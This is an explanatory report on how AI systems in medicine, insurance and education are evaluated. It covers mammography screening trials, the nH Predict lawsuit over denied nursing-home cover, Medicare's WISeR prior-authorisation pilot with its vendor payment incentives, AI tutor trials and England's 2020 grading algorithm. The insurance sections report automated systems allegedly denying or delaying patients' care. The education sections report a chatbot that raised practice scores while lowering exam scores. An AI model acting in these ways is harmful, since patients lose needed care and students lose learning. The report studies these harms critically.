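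In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues followed the women for two years. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the upper limit of 1.18 meets that test. But the interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference, so the 12% reduction announced in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) could be due to chance.

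Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but this alone doesn't show that patients benefited. The trial measured sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and interval cancers, so finding more harmless cancers would also raise it. Even if the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the control group (93 instead of 82), its sensitivity would have been 78%.

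Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Because women were randomly assigned, the two groups should have been about equally prone to cancer, so most of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced after the two years or not at all. The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Most of the extra cancers were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue, but were still small. About half of the increase in cancers that had not begun to spread was in the most worrying grade, and none was in the mildest. Later screening rounds should show more clearly how many women benefited from an early diagnosis.

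In this trial, the hospital's interests largely coincided with the women's. The AI cut radiologists' readings by nearly half, and the women were not noticeably worse off and quite possibly better off. The result applies to one AI system and one type of mammography machine, used by fairly experienced radiologists in one country.

### What most trials measure

Few medical AI products have faced a comparable test. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh and colleagues, 2026) looked for trials of every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared by December 2025. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that only 2.5% had a registered prospective trial. Three devices (0.2%) had one that evaluated outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission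 to hospital. The search covered one US trial register, so it would miss trials registered elsewhere, such as LungIMPACT. Not every device needs an outcome trial, since software that only saves a technician some measuring can be useful if it measures correctly.

Patients also care about things that death and readmission rates don't measure, such as pain, tiredness and whether they can manage at home. *The role of patient-reported outcome measures in trials* (Pearce and colleagues, 2023) examined 627 registered trials of AI in healthcare and found that 152 (24%) included questions to patients about their health or experience, or questions about usability. The share with questions about how patients felt must be smaller, since usability questions don't measure health. In heart medicine, *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* (2025) found no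 trial that used patient-reported outcomes.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) concludes that AI decision-support systems demonstrably change what clinicians do, but that there is much less evidence that they change what happens to patients. The systems may still help patients, but a hospital buying one usually can't know whether it will.

### Asking patients

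A patient-reported outcome measure is a questionnaire about symptoms, daily activities or quality of life that patients answer themselves. It differs from a satisfaction survey, in which patients can give high marks to a kind doctor whose treatment didn't work. For the woman with the broken hip, a useful question would be whether she could climb her stairs six weeks after leaving the nursing home.

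A hospital could judge an AI system this way by randomly choosing which patients' care involves the software, giving all patients the same questionnaire before treatment and some months afterwards, and comparing how the two groups' answers changed. The comparison group is essential because patients often cannot tell what the software contributed. In the Kenyan trial, for example, they never saw its advice.

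The answers can be misleading if many patients don't reply. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients recover well and 400 badly. If half of those who recover well and a fifth of those who recover badly return the questionnaire, 300 of the 380 replies, or 79%, will describe a good recovery, although only 60% of all the patients had one. Random assignment won't correct this if the software affects who replies, for instance because patients sent home too early are too ill to fill in forms.

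The questions may also be poor. *Artificial intelligence and patient reported outcomes in ophthalmology* (2026) found that half the patient-reported measures in studies of AI for eye care had not been validated, meaning checked to confirm that they measure what they are meant to. Even a good question can be ambiguous. The woman might say she can climb the stairs when she means that she can climb them holding her daughter's arm. Weinfurt and Reeve (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and the future of patient-centered outcomes*, note that a trained interviewer can clear up such misunderstandings but that interviewing everyone is impractical. They suggest that AI might conduct the interviews.

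If a hospital's income depended on patients' answers to the questionnaire, Campbell's law would apply here too. Staff could send the questionnaire when patients were likely to answer favourably, or help them fill it in. Having an independent body collect the answers would make this harder, but that body would still have to wait months for a hip to heal before asking about the result.

### Trials that outlast the model

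Developers reasonably object to demands for outcome trials because the model is out of date by the time the results arrive. MASAI enrolled its first participants in April 2021 and published its interval cancer results in January 2026. The Kenyan trial was much quicker, but GPT-4o was already an old model when the results appeared, and Agweyu and colleagues call their findings "a temporal benchmark rather than a fixed estimate of capability". They add that detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths could take more than 100,000 patients. Requiring such a trial before each new version could be used would delay improvements for patients.

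*ESR Essentials* (2025), guidance from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, recommends clinical outcomes as the main measures in trials but acknowledges that data on interval cancers may take years to collect. Some use of intermediate measures is therefore unavoidable, but it is hard to choose a quicker measure that predicts the slower one. Reporting time seemed a sensible choice for lung cancer, but the results of LungIMPACT cast doubt on it.

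A measure that worked for one version may also fail for the next. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compared the software used in MASAI with a newer version on past mammograms. The new version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For mammograms of women who later developed interval cancers, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. On this evidence, the upgrade would not catch more of the cancers that radiologists miss, though a hospital that checked only the first figure would expect it to.

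Hospitals can at least choose intermediate measures closer to patient outcomes, such as the time until a CT scan instead of the time until a report. They can also begin with a silent trial, in which the software analyzes real patients' data but clinicians don't see its output. This is a safe way to check accuracy locally, though Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reports that some silent trials used measures with no clinical value. Silent trials also can't show what clinicians would do with the output.

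A hospital could keep testing an AI tool after deployment by switching a function on and off by day, as LungIMPACT did. It could repeat the test whenever the developer made a major update, and follow what happened to patients while the software was in use. This method suits a tool that reorders a queue better than one that gives advice. Agweyu and colleagues assigned the AI to officers rather than to individual visits because an officer who had learned something from it would have used that knowledge on the next patient, even without the software.

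## What happened when insurers used algorithms to decide on cover?

Insurers use software to help decide which treatments to pay for. Two American cases are documented well enough to follow in detail. In one, patients are suing the insurer UnitedHealth over its forecasting program, nH Predict. In the other, the US government is paying technology companies to review requests for treatment under Medicare, its insurance for people who are disabled or at least 65.

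### How a request becomes a decision

Under prior authorisation, an insurer pays for a treatment only if it approved the treatment in advance. This is meant to save money and to spare patients treatment that does them little good. Doctors who are paid for each procedure have a reason to do too many, and an unnecessary operation can injure a patient.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, credits prior authorisation with helping to cut spending on five outpatient procedures, including eyelid surgery and botulinum toxin injections, in its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025). Medicare spent $51 million on these procedures in the last six months of 2019 and $35 million in the same months of 2023. Those figures don't show whether patients were worse off, but an evaluation of prior authorisation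 for regular, non-emergency ambulance rides found no increase in emergency care, hospital stays or deaths.

A doctor's office usually starts by sending the insurer a request and the patient's records. Software checks that the request is complete, compares it with the insurer's rules and may approve a simple case at once. A nurse reviews the rest and can approve those that meet the rules. If the nurse can't approve a request, it goes to a physician who works for the insurer, and usually only the physician can deny it.

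Software in this arrangement never denies a request by itself, but it can affect who is denied. A physician who opens a file the software has marked as doubtful already has a reason to say no. Patients can also lose treatment without a denial if the doctor's office gives up on the paperwork or the answer comes too late.

Insurers also review care that has already begun. They may approve a week in a nursing home and then decide, week by week, whether to pay for more. The hypothetical woman with the broken hip lost her cover in this kind of review, for which UnitedHealth uses its forecasting program.

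### nH Predict and the physician's signature

UnitedHealth sells Medicare Advantage plans, which are private plans that provide Medicare benefits. The government pays these plans a set amount for each member, so a plan that spends less on care generally has more left over. In July 2019 UnitedHealth began using nH Predict for patients in skilled nursing facilities, where people recover after a hospital stay. The program compares a patient with past patients to forecast how long the patient will need care. It came from naviHealth, which UnitedHealth has since bought.

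The lawsuit, *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in November 2023. The plaintiffs, who include the estates of five patients, hope to represent patients across the country. They allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny cover, and that the company judged staff by how closely they followed the algorithm's forecasts.

The company calls the first allegation false. It says the coordinators who follow a patient's progress may approve care but not deny it, and that a physician makes every denial. No court has yet decided who is right.

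Both sides could be partly right. Suppose a physician signs the letter that ends the woman's cover on day 17. He made the decision if he read her file and was free to extend her stay, but the software effectively made it if he signed dozens of letters that morning and his managers penalized him for departing from the forecast. The signature would look the same either way, so the outcome of the case may depend on how the company trained, paid and disciplined its staff.

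In October 2024, the majority staff of a US Senate subcommittee published an investigation of Medicare Advantage insurers. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), the investigation confirmed that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the insurer began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

The figure measures how often the insurer denied care. It is still only an allegation that the denials lacked proper justification. The figure also can't separate the algorithm's effect from naviHealth's, because UnitedHealth started using both in the same year. A contractor with stricter reviewers and no algorithm might also have denied more. Soon afterwards, the pandemic also changed how hospitals and nursing homes worked. The increase is a good reason to investigate, and the court treated it as one.

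### What the patients' lawyers may see

In February 2025 a judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The other two, for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith, survived because UnitedHealth had told members in its documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide on their insurance claims. The judge later confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of those documents.

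So the court will consider whether the insurer kept its promise about who would decide, which is a separate question from whether the decisions were medically right. A patient might have a claim even if the software was right to refuse cover, and might have none if a careless physician wrongly refused it. The patients would apparently have had no basis for these claims if the insurer had not chosen to say in its documents who would decide.

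UnitedHealth then asked the court to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named patients' cases, and the court refused. On 9 March 2026, magistrate judge Shannon Elkins ruled on what the company must hand over.

| Subject | UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Documents on how it works, its goals and whether its designers meant it to supplant physicians' decisions | Its data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
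| Money | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle care after hospital, and on expected savings | The value, revenue and profits of the wider business |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who made recommendations on this care | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Investigations | Documents on government investigations of AI in decisions on this care | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
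| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and the members' names | |
| Decision-makers | Names and contact details of those involved in ending cover for 300 patients | The names for all other patients |

The limit of 300 patients is a compromise. UnitedHealth said that thousands of current and former employees had been involved in the notices that ended patients' cover, which is an unusually literal example of Bovens's "problem of many hands".

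The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota also let the lawyers see documents from 2017 onwards, although UnitedHealth wanted the documents to start in July 2019. With the earlier documents, the lawyers can compare training, incentives and denials before and after the program arrived, which is much closer to the evidence we need to interpret the Senate figure.

Keeping the source code secret probably won't hurt the patients' case much, since their claims concern what people did and what the company promised. But it limits what anyone can learn about the forecasts, and even if the patients win, they may never find out why the program gave one of them 17 days instead of 30. The company does have to produce its internal documents about nH Predict, which may include checks of the program's accuracy.

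The case is moving slowly. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Motion to Amend* (2026), filed in August, described it as in the early stages of discovery. Lawyers had not yet questioned any witness under oath about the facts, or begun to argue over whether the case can go ahead for all patients. The two sides were disputing a new theory of damages, that UnitedHealth had obtained inflated payments from the government by misstating its costs. The company denies this and wants to add the defence that nobody can use such a lawsuit to challenge rates a regulator has approved. A ruling may eventually change how insurers behave, but there had been none after nearly three years, and a patient in a nursing home needs an answer within days.

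### A pilot in traditional Medicare

Most people with traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, had never needed prior authorisation for ordinary procedures. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, describes the case of Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who for several years had driven two and a half hours to Oklahoma City every quarter for a spinal injection to treat back pain. When he arrived in February 2026, he learned that he now needed approval. He went back for the injection about a month later, which brought his driving time for the two trips to ten hours. The clinic then asked him to come a third time to fill in a form about how he felt, and he hasn't gone.

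Curry's injections fall under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR). The pilot began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031. CMS appointed one technology company in each state to review requests for 13 services it considers prone to fraud or waste, including spinal injections, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. It tried to choose treatments that could safely wait. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that in April CMS postponed the reviews for two of the services, including deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease.

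Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the company, or vendor, uses software and clinicians to compare each request with Medicare's existing rules. It should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. An approval lasts 120 days. Before denying a request, the vendor must have a clinician review it and confirm that it doesn't meet the rules. After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as necessary and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the specialty.

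Doctors can also skip the request and treat the patient immediately, but Medicare then holds back payment while the vendor reviews the treatment, and the doctor may not be paid. A doctor who has made at least ten requests and had at least 90% of them approved by a vendor becomes exempt from both kinds of review for a year or more.

A patient can't immediately appeal the vendor's denial of a request, because Medicare's appeal rights apply to denied claims, and a claim exists only after someone has provided the treatment and billed for it. To appeal, the patient has to find a doctor willing to provide the treatment knowing that Medicare will refuse the bill. Someone might take that risk over $300, but few people would risk the price of a spinal operation.

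### What a denial is worth to the vendor

Vendors earn a share of the spending that their denials prevent. An approval earns them nothing. For each denial that stands, CMS calculates the payment as follows:

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is the average amount Medicare recently paid in that area when a patient had the treatment. The discount is the share of such claims that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, and it removes savings that Medicare would have made anyway. The quality multiplier is 100% if the vendor scores at least 85 for things like accuracy and speed, 95% if it scores from 60 to 84, and 90% if it scores lower.

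For a treatment with a benchmark of $1,000 and a discount of 3%, a vendor with a good quality score earns $242.50 ($1,000 × 0.97 × 0.25) for each denial that stands.

If the doctor treats the patient anyway and wins an appeal, CMS takes back the vendor's payment for the denial. This reduces the vendor's expected payment per denial from $242.50 to $242.50 × (1 − *a* × *r*), where *a* is the probability that someone appeals and *r* is the probability that the appeal succeeds. If 80% of appeals succeed, the expected payment depends on how often people appeal.

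| Share of denials that people appeal | Vendor's expected pay per denial |
|---|---|
| 1% | $240.56 |
| 10% | $223.10 |
| 50% | $145.50 |
| 100% | $48.50 |

The second row is roughly the pattern in Medicare Advantage, where few patients appeal and most of those who do succeed. In that row, the clawback would recover $19.40 of the $242.50. It could be smaller in the pilot, because patients must have the treatment before they can appeal a denied request. If only one patient in ten appealed, a vendor would keep 90% of its money even if every appeal succeeded.

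A clawback also leaves the vendor no worse off than if it had approved the request, apart from its costs. To make a denial worth nothing on average in the second row, CMS would have to add a fine of about $2,800 for every lost appeal, more than eleven times the payment. But vendors would then start to approve doubtful requests, including those for treatment that might harm the patient.

Resubmissions protect patients more than appeals do. If the doctor tries again within 120 days and the vendor approves the request, the vendor earns nothing from the first denial. If half of denied requests succeed this way, the expected pay in the second row falls to about $112. The vendor also pays for the extra reviews. If these cost an average of $40 per denial, it would still make money from denials unless more than about 82% of them were approved on resubmission. The protection works best for patients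 whose doctors have the staff to keep trying.

The quality multiplier has a limited effect. A vendor that fell from the best score to the worst would lose 10% of its pay, and could recover the loss by issuing about 11% more denials that stood. CMS also has stronger measures, according to its *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. It audits decisions and can withhold payment or remove a vendor from the pilot. For a company hoping for several more years of income, the threat of removal could easily outweigh $242.50. How much these measures deter vendors depends on how often CMS audits them and whether it is willing to act.

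None of this proves that any vendor has denied a justified request in order to make money. Doctors have the opposite incentive, since they earn from the injections they recommend, and a Medicare Advantage insurer may gain even more from a denial than a WISeR vendor does. But CMS could have avoided giving vendors an incentive to deny requests. Hanson notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that the regional contractors who normally process Medicare claims are paid for the cost of their reviews, so they don't earn more by denying claims.

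### The first months on record

Much of what is known about the pilot's first months comes from another lawsuit, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, brought against CMS in March 2026 to get documents about WISeR. EFF published about 1,000 pages in September, and Cohen and Guariglia (2026) announced over 800 more in October in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*. EFF opposes much of what the pilot does, so its choice of examples is not neutral, but the documents are CMS's own.

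About a month before the launch, Innovaccer, the vendor for Ohio, warned CMS that its software was incomplete and not fully tested. CMS would not delay, so the company said it would automatically approve every request until the software was ready, even though its payment terms rewarded denials.

Other requests waited far longer than three days, including one that EFF found had gone unanswered for 83 days. In the letters that Hanson describes, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey vendor, on 6 February that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Three weeks later, CMS wrote to Zyter in Arizona after learning that the company had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients.

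Poor preparation is a more likely cause of these delays than the payment formula, because a vendor earns nothing from a request it hasn't decided. A delay can be worse for the patient than a denial, since there is no decision to challenge. In a survey about Innovaccer, one respondent described patients "crying in pain because their procedures are being delayed". People with complaints are more likely to answer such surveys, so the replies show that the problem was real but not how common it was.

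Hanson cites more systematic evidence from Washington. In an April survey of 16 hospitals there, procedures that once took about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to get approved. Fierce Healthcare's *AI-powered prior authorizations for Medicare have greatly delayed care* describes a report that standard approvals had gone from three days to between 15 and 20, and that nearly 100 patients were waiting for spinal injections. The hospitals lose income when procedures don't happen, and a senator who opposes the pilot published their figures. Still, CMS's own letters describe similar delays elsewhere.

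The records on denials are harder to interpret. According to EFF, two vendors together denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix in Washington, denied more requests than it approved. A high denial rate might be right for treatments that CMS chose because it suspected waste. But the count also includes requests denied because of missing documents or technical errors, regardless of whether the patient needed treatment. On 17 March, CMS told Virtix that some of its decision letters were blank or unfinished, and that its "denial patterns" raised doubts about whether it was following CMS's guidance.

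CMS sent its sternest letter to Innovaccer, which had missed an extended deadline for its online portal. CMS demanded a plan to correct this and threatened to withhold payment. Genzeon replied to its letter, saying that it took "full responsibility" and had dealt with most causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed a late start, called its problems technical, and said it had been meeting the deadlines since 28 February. The released records contain no written replies from Virtix or Innovaccer.

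CMS's exchange with the vendors meets Bovens's definition of accountability, because CMS demanded explanations, questioned the vendors' conduct and threatened consequences. But the vendors were answering to the agency that pays them, and patients learned of the exchange months later through a campaign group's lawsuit. CMS advises patients with questions about a decision to contact their doctor or supplier, although neither made the decision.

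### CMS's defence

CMS had promised before the launch that "licensed clinicians, not machines" would make the final decision when a request failed Medicare's rules. CMS (2025) also said that the pilot would not change what Medicare covers. In its account of the payment method, CMS says that a vendor is paid only once for a patient's treatment, however often the doctor resubmits the request, and must pay for each review itself. CMS argues that this gives vendors a reason to decide correctly the first time.

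The argument is sound for a patient whose doctor will persist, because a wrong denial then costs the vendor money and earns it nothing, but it is much weaker for a patient like Curry, who may stop making the journey. Clinician review could protect such patients if the clinicians are willing and able to disagree with the software. The released records contain little information on whether they are, and EFF notes that little is known about the AI systems.

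CMS says it is reviewing feedback and will refine the pilot, and its letters show that it noticed several failures within weeks. As Hanson points out, the letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. *Newsweek*, which published Hanson's article, had asked CMS for comment but had not yet printed a reply.

### Fewer treatments

The pilot has reduced the number of procedures. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett that compared the six pilot states with other states over the first six months. Relative to the other states, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%. Services outside the pilot did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the pilot caused the drop. The data included patients without Medicare, so the fall among patients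 in the pilot may have been larger.

Whether this is good news depends on which treatments disappeared. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges that the study can't show whether patients needed them. Suppose doctors in one area used to give 1,000 injections a year, of which 300 were pointless. A 15% drop removes 150. If all of these came from the pointless 300, the pilot saved money and spared patients an unnecessary spinal injection. If the drop was spread evenly, Medicare saved the same amount, but patients missed 105 injections that would have helped them.

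CMS could learn more by following the patients, and has said it may look at whether they later need surgery or stronger painkillers, go to hospital unexpectedly, or die. These would be far better measures than savings, but the vendors' quality scores are currently based on how accurate and fast their decisions are, so their pay doesn't depend on what happens to the people they turn down.

### An attempt at repeal

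Congress has the power to end the pilot, and in 2026 it got an unexpected chance to do so. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* that the notice creating WISeR substantially affected the rights of patients and those who treat them, and was therefore a rule that CMS should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. The decision allowed opponents to seek a vote on repeal.

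Olsen (2026), in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*, reports that a July attempt in the Senate to end the pilot failed along party lines, and Hanson gives the count as 46 to 50. Some Republicans had also opposed the pilot. A month earlier, the Republican-led House appropriations committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for WISeR or anything like it in traditional Medicare. That bill stalled, and Congress passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running. That law expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents could try to cut off the money in the bill that replaces it.

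## Do better scores mean that students learn more or are judged fairly?

Schools already test their students, so they should find it easier than insurers to learn whether software helps people. But a score shows what a student has learned only if the student did the work alone, and AI can raise scores when the student didn't. A grade is fair only if it reflects the student's own work, and AI can keep grades in line with earlier years even when they don't reflect it.

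### A chatbot that helped until the exam

A school can judge an AI tutor by how many practice problems students solve with it, but students need to be able to solve such problems later on their own. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) measured both at a large high school in Turkey.

Nearly 1,000 students attended four 90-minute maths sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students worked through practice problems, then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers randomly assigned each class one kind of help during practice. Some classes had only notes and a textbook, while others had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions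 to give hints and withhold the answer.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

The scores for the two AI groups are estimates adjusted for differences such as students' earlier grades. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but left exam scores almost unchanged. A school that looked only at practice scores would have bought GPT Tutor expecting a large improvement that did not appear in the exam.

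GPT Tutor's instructions also included the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes. GPT Base had neither and answered correctly only 51% of the time, so it could have harmed students by teaching them mistakes or by doing the work for them.

Bastani and colleagues think it was mostly the latter. On problems where GPT Base often got the logic wrong, its users did worse in practice but not clearly worse on the matching exam problem. Errors in arithmetic, which the students should have been able to spot, hurt their practice scores about as much as errors in logic. Both findings suggest that students were copying. The chat records fit this explanation, since users of GPT Base most often just asked for the answer, while users of GPT Tutor increasingly attempted the problem first. But the two chatbots differed in two ways, so the experiment can't show exactly how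 much each difference mattered.

The students didn't notice the problem, so a satisfaction survey would have misled the school as badly as the practice scores did. Those who had used GPT Base did not believe they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor believed they had done better in the exam.

Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school maths than GPT-4 did, so students are less likely to be misled by wrong answers but more likely to get good marks by copying.

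### Trials in which students learned more

Ordinary chatbots don't always harm learning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates at an American college up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They let a randomly chosen half of the groups use AI. On a test taken immediately afterwards without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead.

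How students used the chatbot seems to have mattered. Most users asked it to explain things, and they kept their advantage. The roughly 9% who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays on the day, but had lost that advantage a week later, when they wrote without AI. Students chose how to use AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the pattern matches the one in Turkey, and a teacher who saw only the first essays would have missed the later loss.

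*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest positive result. Two of its authors also worked on the Turkish study. The trial covered 7,200 students. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis, and the researchers randomly chose which classes got the tools immediately and which got them a term later. The tools were tutors that set extra practice, coaches that questioned students before explaining anything, and role-plays with simulated clients.

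The researchers measured learning mainly with supervised paper exams, and compared each class with earlier years of the same course. Classes with the tools gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, or 0.32 in an analysis of individual students. A gain of 0.3 would move a student from the middle of a typical class to about the 62nd percentile. The estimate is imprecise, since the confidence interval for classes runs from 0.02 to 0.51, but even a gain half as large would be worthwhile.

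Course evaluations did not improve, so a university that judged the tools by its usual satisfaction scores would have concluded that they did nothing. If it had instead asked students about the AI directly, it would have received very favorable answers, because 16 times as many students said the tools had improved their education as said the tools had made it worse.

Li and colleagues attribute the gain to the instructors' freedom to design their own tools. This is plausible, but the trial did not compare instructors' tools with ready-made ones, so it can't confirm this. Of the students who said what they valued most, nearly half mentioned practice and preparation for exams, so some of the gain may reflect better preparation for one exam rather than a wider understanding of the subject.

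Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, studied a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei where every student had the same chatbot and only the choice of problems differed. A random half worked through a fixed sequence. For the others, an algorithm chose how hard the next problem should be, using signs such as how many serious attempts the last one had taken. The second group scored 0.15 standard deviations higher in a written exam without AI. This suggests that developers can improve a tutor by aiming at what students have mastered, and by checking the result in an exam the tutor can't help with. It doesn't show that the chatbot was better than no chatbot, since everyone had it.

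### An assistant for the teacher

Teachers can also hand over work to AI that matters more than it seems to. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen teachers at a chain of Turkish private schools. The trial ran for ten weeks in the spring of 2025 with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. The assistant was a version of ChatGPT adapted to the national curriculum, and teachers mostly used it to write lecture notes, assignments and exams.

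Students whose teachers had the assistant found their classes less enjoyable, interesting and important. Their motivation fell by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of a class to about the 46th percentile. Their external exam results did not change on average, but among students of weaker teachers, both exam results and confidence fell.

The usual argument for such assistants is that they save teachers time and produce more material. The trial might have looked like a success by that measure, although Sungu told The Hechinger Report, in an article republished by FutureEd, that correcting AI material takes as much time as using it saves. The students needed lessons that held their attention, which a count of worksheets doesn't measure.

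The researchers did not watch any classes or examine the material, so they can only guess why the lessons got worse. Sungu suspects that strong teachers revise the assistant's output while weaker ones use it as it is. "Weaker" teachers are those whose students had lower marks before the trial, and those marks may reflect the students as much as the teacher. The comparison group could also use other AI tools, so the trial tested the effect of supplying this assistant, not of AI in general.

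### How England graded students who had sat no exams

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic. They included A-levels, which students take at about 18 and on which most university places depend. The government asked Ofqual, the exams regulator, to keep grades broadly in line with those of earlier years. Universities and employers needed to know what an A meant, and teachers setting grades on their own would probably be generous.

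Schools sent in the grade they thought each student would have got, together with a ranking of the students in each subject. For larger classes the algorithm set the teachers' grades aside and used the ranking. It first worked out how many of each grade a class should receive:

share of the class = *c* + *r* × (*q* − *p*)

Here *c* is the share of students who achieved the grade in that subject at that school in recent years. The algorithm used results in GCSEs, the exams students take at about 16, to predict *q*, the share of this year's class that would achieve the grade. It predicted *p* in the same way for the earlier classes. The last term, *r*, is the share of this year's students whose GCSE results were available.

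Suppose a biology class has 25 students, and 20% of earlier classes got an A or better. GCSE results predict 25% for this year's class and 20% for the earlier ones, and 80% of the students have GCSE results available. The share of this year's class given an A or better is then 20% + 0.8 × (25% − 20%), or 24%, which is six students. The student whom the teachers ranked seventh gets a B unless a final national adjustment changes her grade, even if her teachers expected an A and could barely separate her from the student ranked sixth. Her two years of work in biology count only through her place in the ranking, and her GCSE results count only as part of the class's. In a school where one student in 25 usually failed, the method meant that someone in a class of that size had to fail.

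When students received their results on 13 August, about 39% of grades were lower than the teachers had proposed, and about 3.5% were lower by two grades or more. The algorithm had worked by the measure the government had chosen. The share of grades at A or above was 27.6%, compared with 25.2% the year before, while the teachers' grades would have raised it to about 38%. Many of the teachers' grades were surely too high, but the algorithm was built to get the number of As right, and the ranking was its only evidence of who would have earned them.

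Ofqual's method also treated schools differently. In classes of about five or fewer, a ranking and a few past results were not enough to set grades, so Ofqual used the teachers' grades. For classes of up to about 15, it combined the two methods. Private schools have more small classes. Their share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensives, the schools most state pupils attend.

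Students could not appeal directly or challenge the ranking. A school could appeal if someone had used the wrong data or made an administrative error, or if its past results were a poor guide to that year's class, for example after a recent change in its intake. Two days before results came out, ministers promised that a good mark in a mock exam could also be grounds for appeal. Ofqual published rules for this on 15 August and withdrew them the same evening. The remaining option was to sit an exam in the autumn, after most university courses had begun.

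By then students were protesting in the streets, lawyers were preparing court cases, and Scotland had already dropped a similar scheme. On 17 August, Ofqual and the government gave way and let each student keep the higher of the teachers' grade and the algorithm's. For some students, the change came after their chosen university had filled its places.

The appeals could correct a wrong figure in the formula, but they could not address the main objection, which was that the formula took no account of the student's work. The students won their grades through a political fight, which no one could offer as a procedure to a single student with a complaint. Ofqual's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a more recent working paper, includes transparency, fairness and accountability alongside the validity of the marks.

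### AI as an examiner

Essay-marking software at least starts from what the student wrote. In May 2026 a group led from Cambridge published a test of how well AI marks essays. According to OpRaise's *AI in University Assessment*, 125 psychology students at three UK universities volunteered 761 essays that examiners had already marked. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash mark them again. They tried 27 versions of the instructions for each model and combined the marks from the best ones.

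UK universities mark essays out of 100 and sort the marks into bands: First (70 or more), Upper Second (2:1), Lower Second (2:2), Third and Fail. The table shows how closely the combined AI marks matched the examiners'. Its last column gives quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and penalises large disagreements most.

| University | Same band | Average gap in marks | Weighted kappa |
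|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 63% | 5.2 | 0.61 |
| Nottingham | 53% | 5.2 | 0.42 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 35% | 8.3 | 0.33 |

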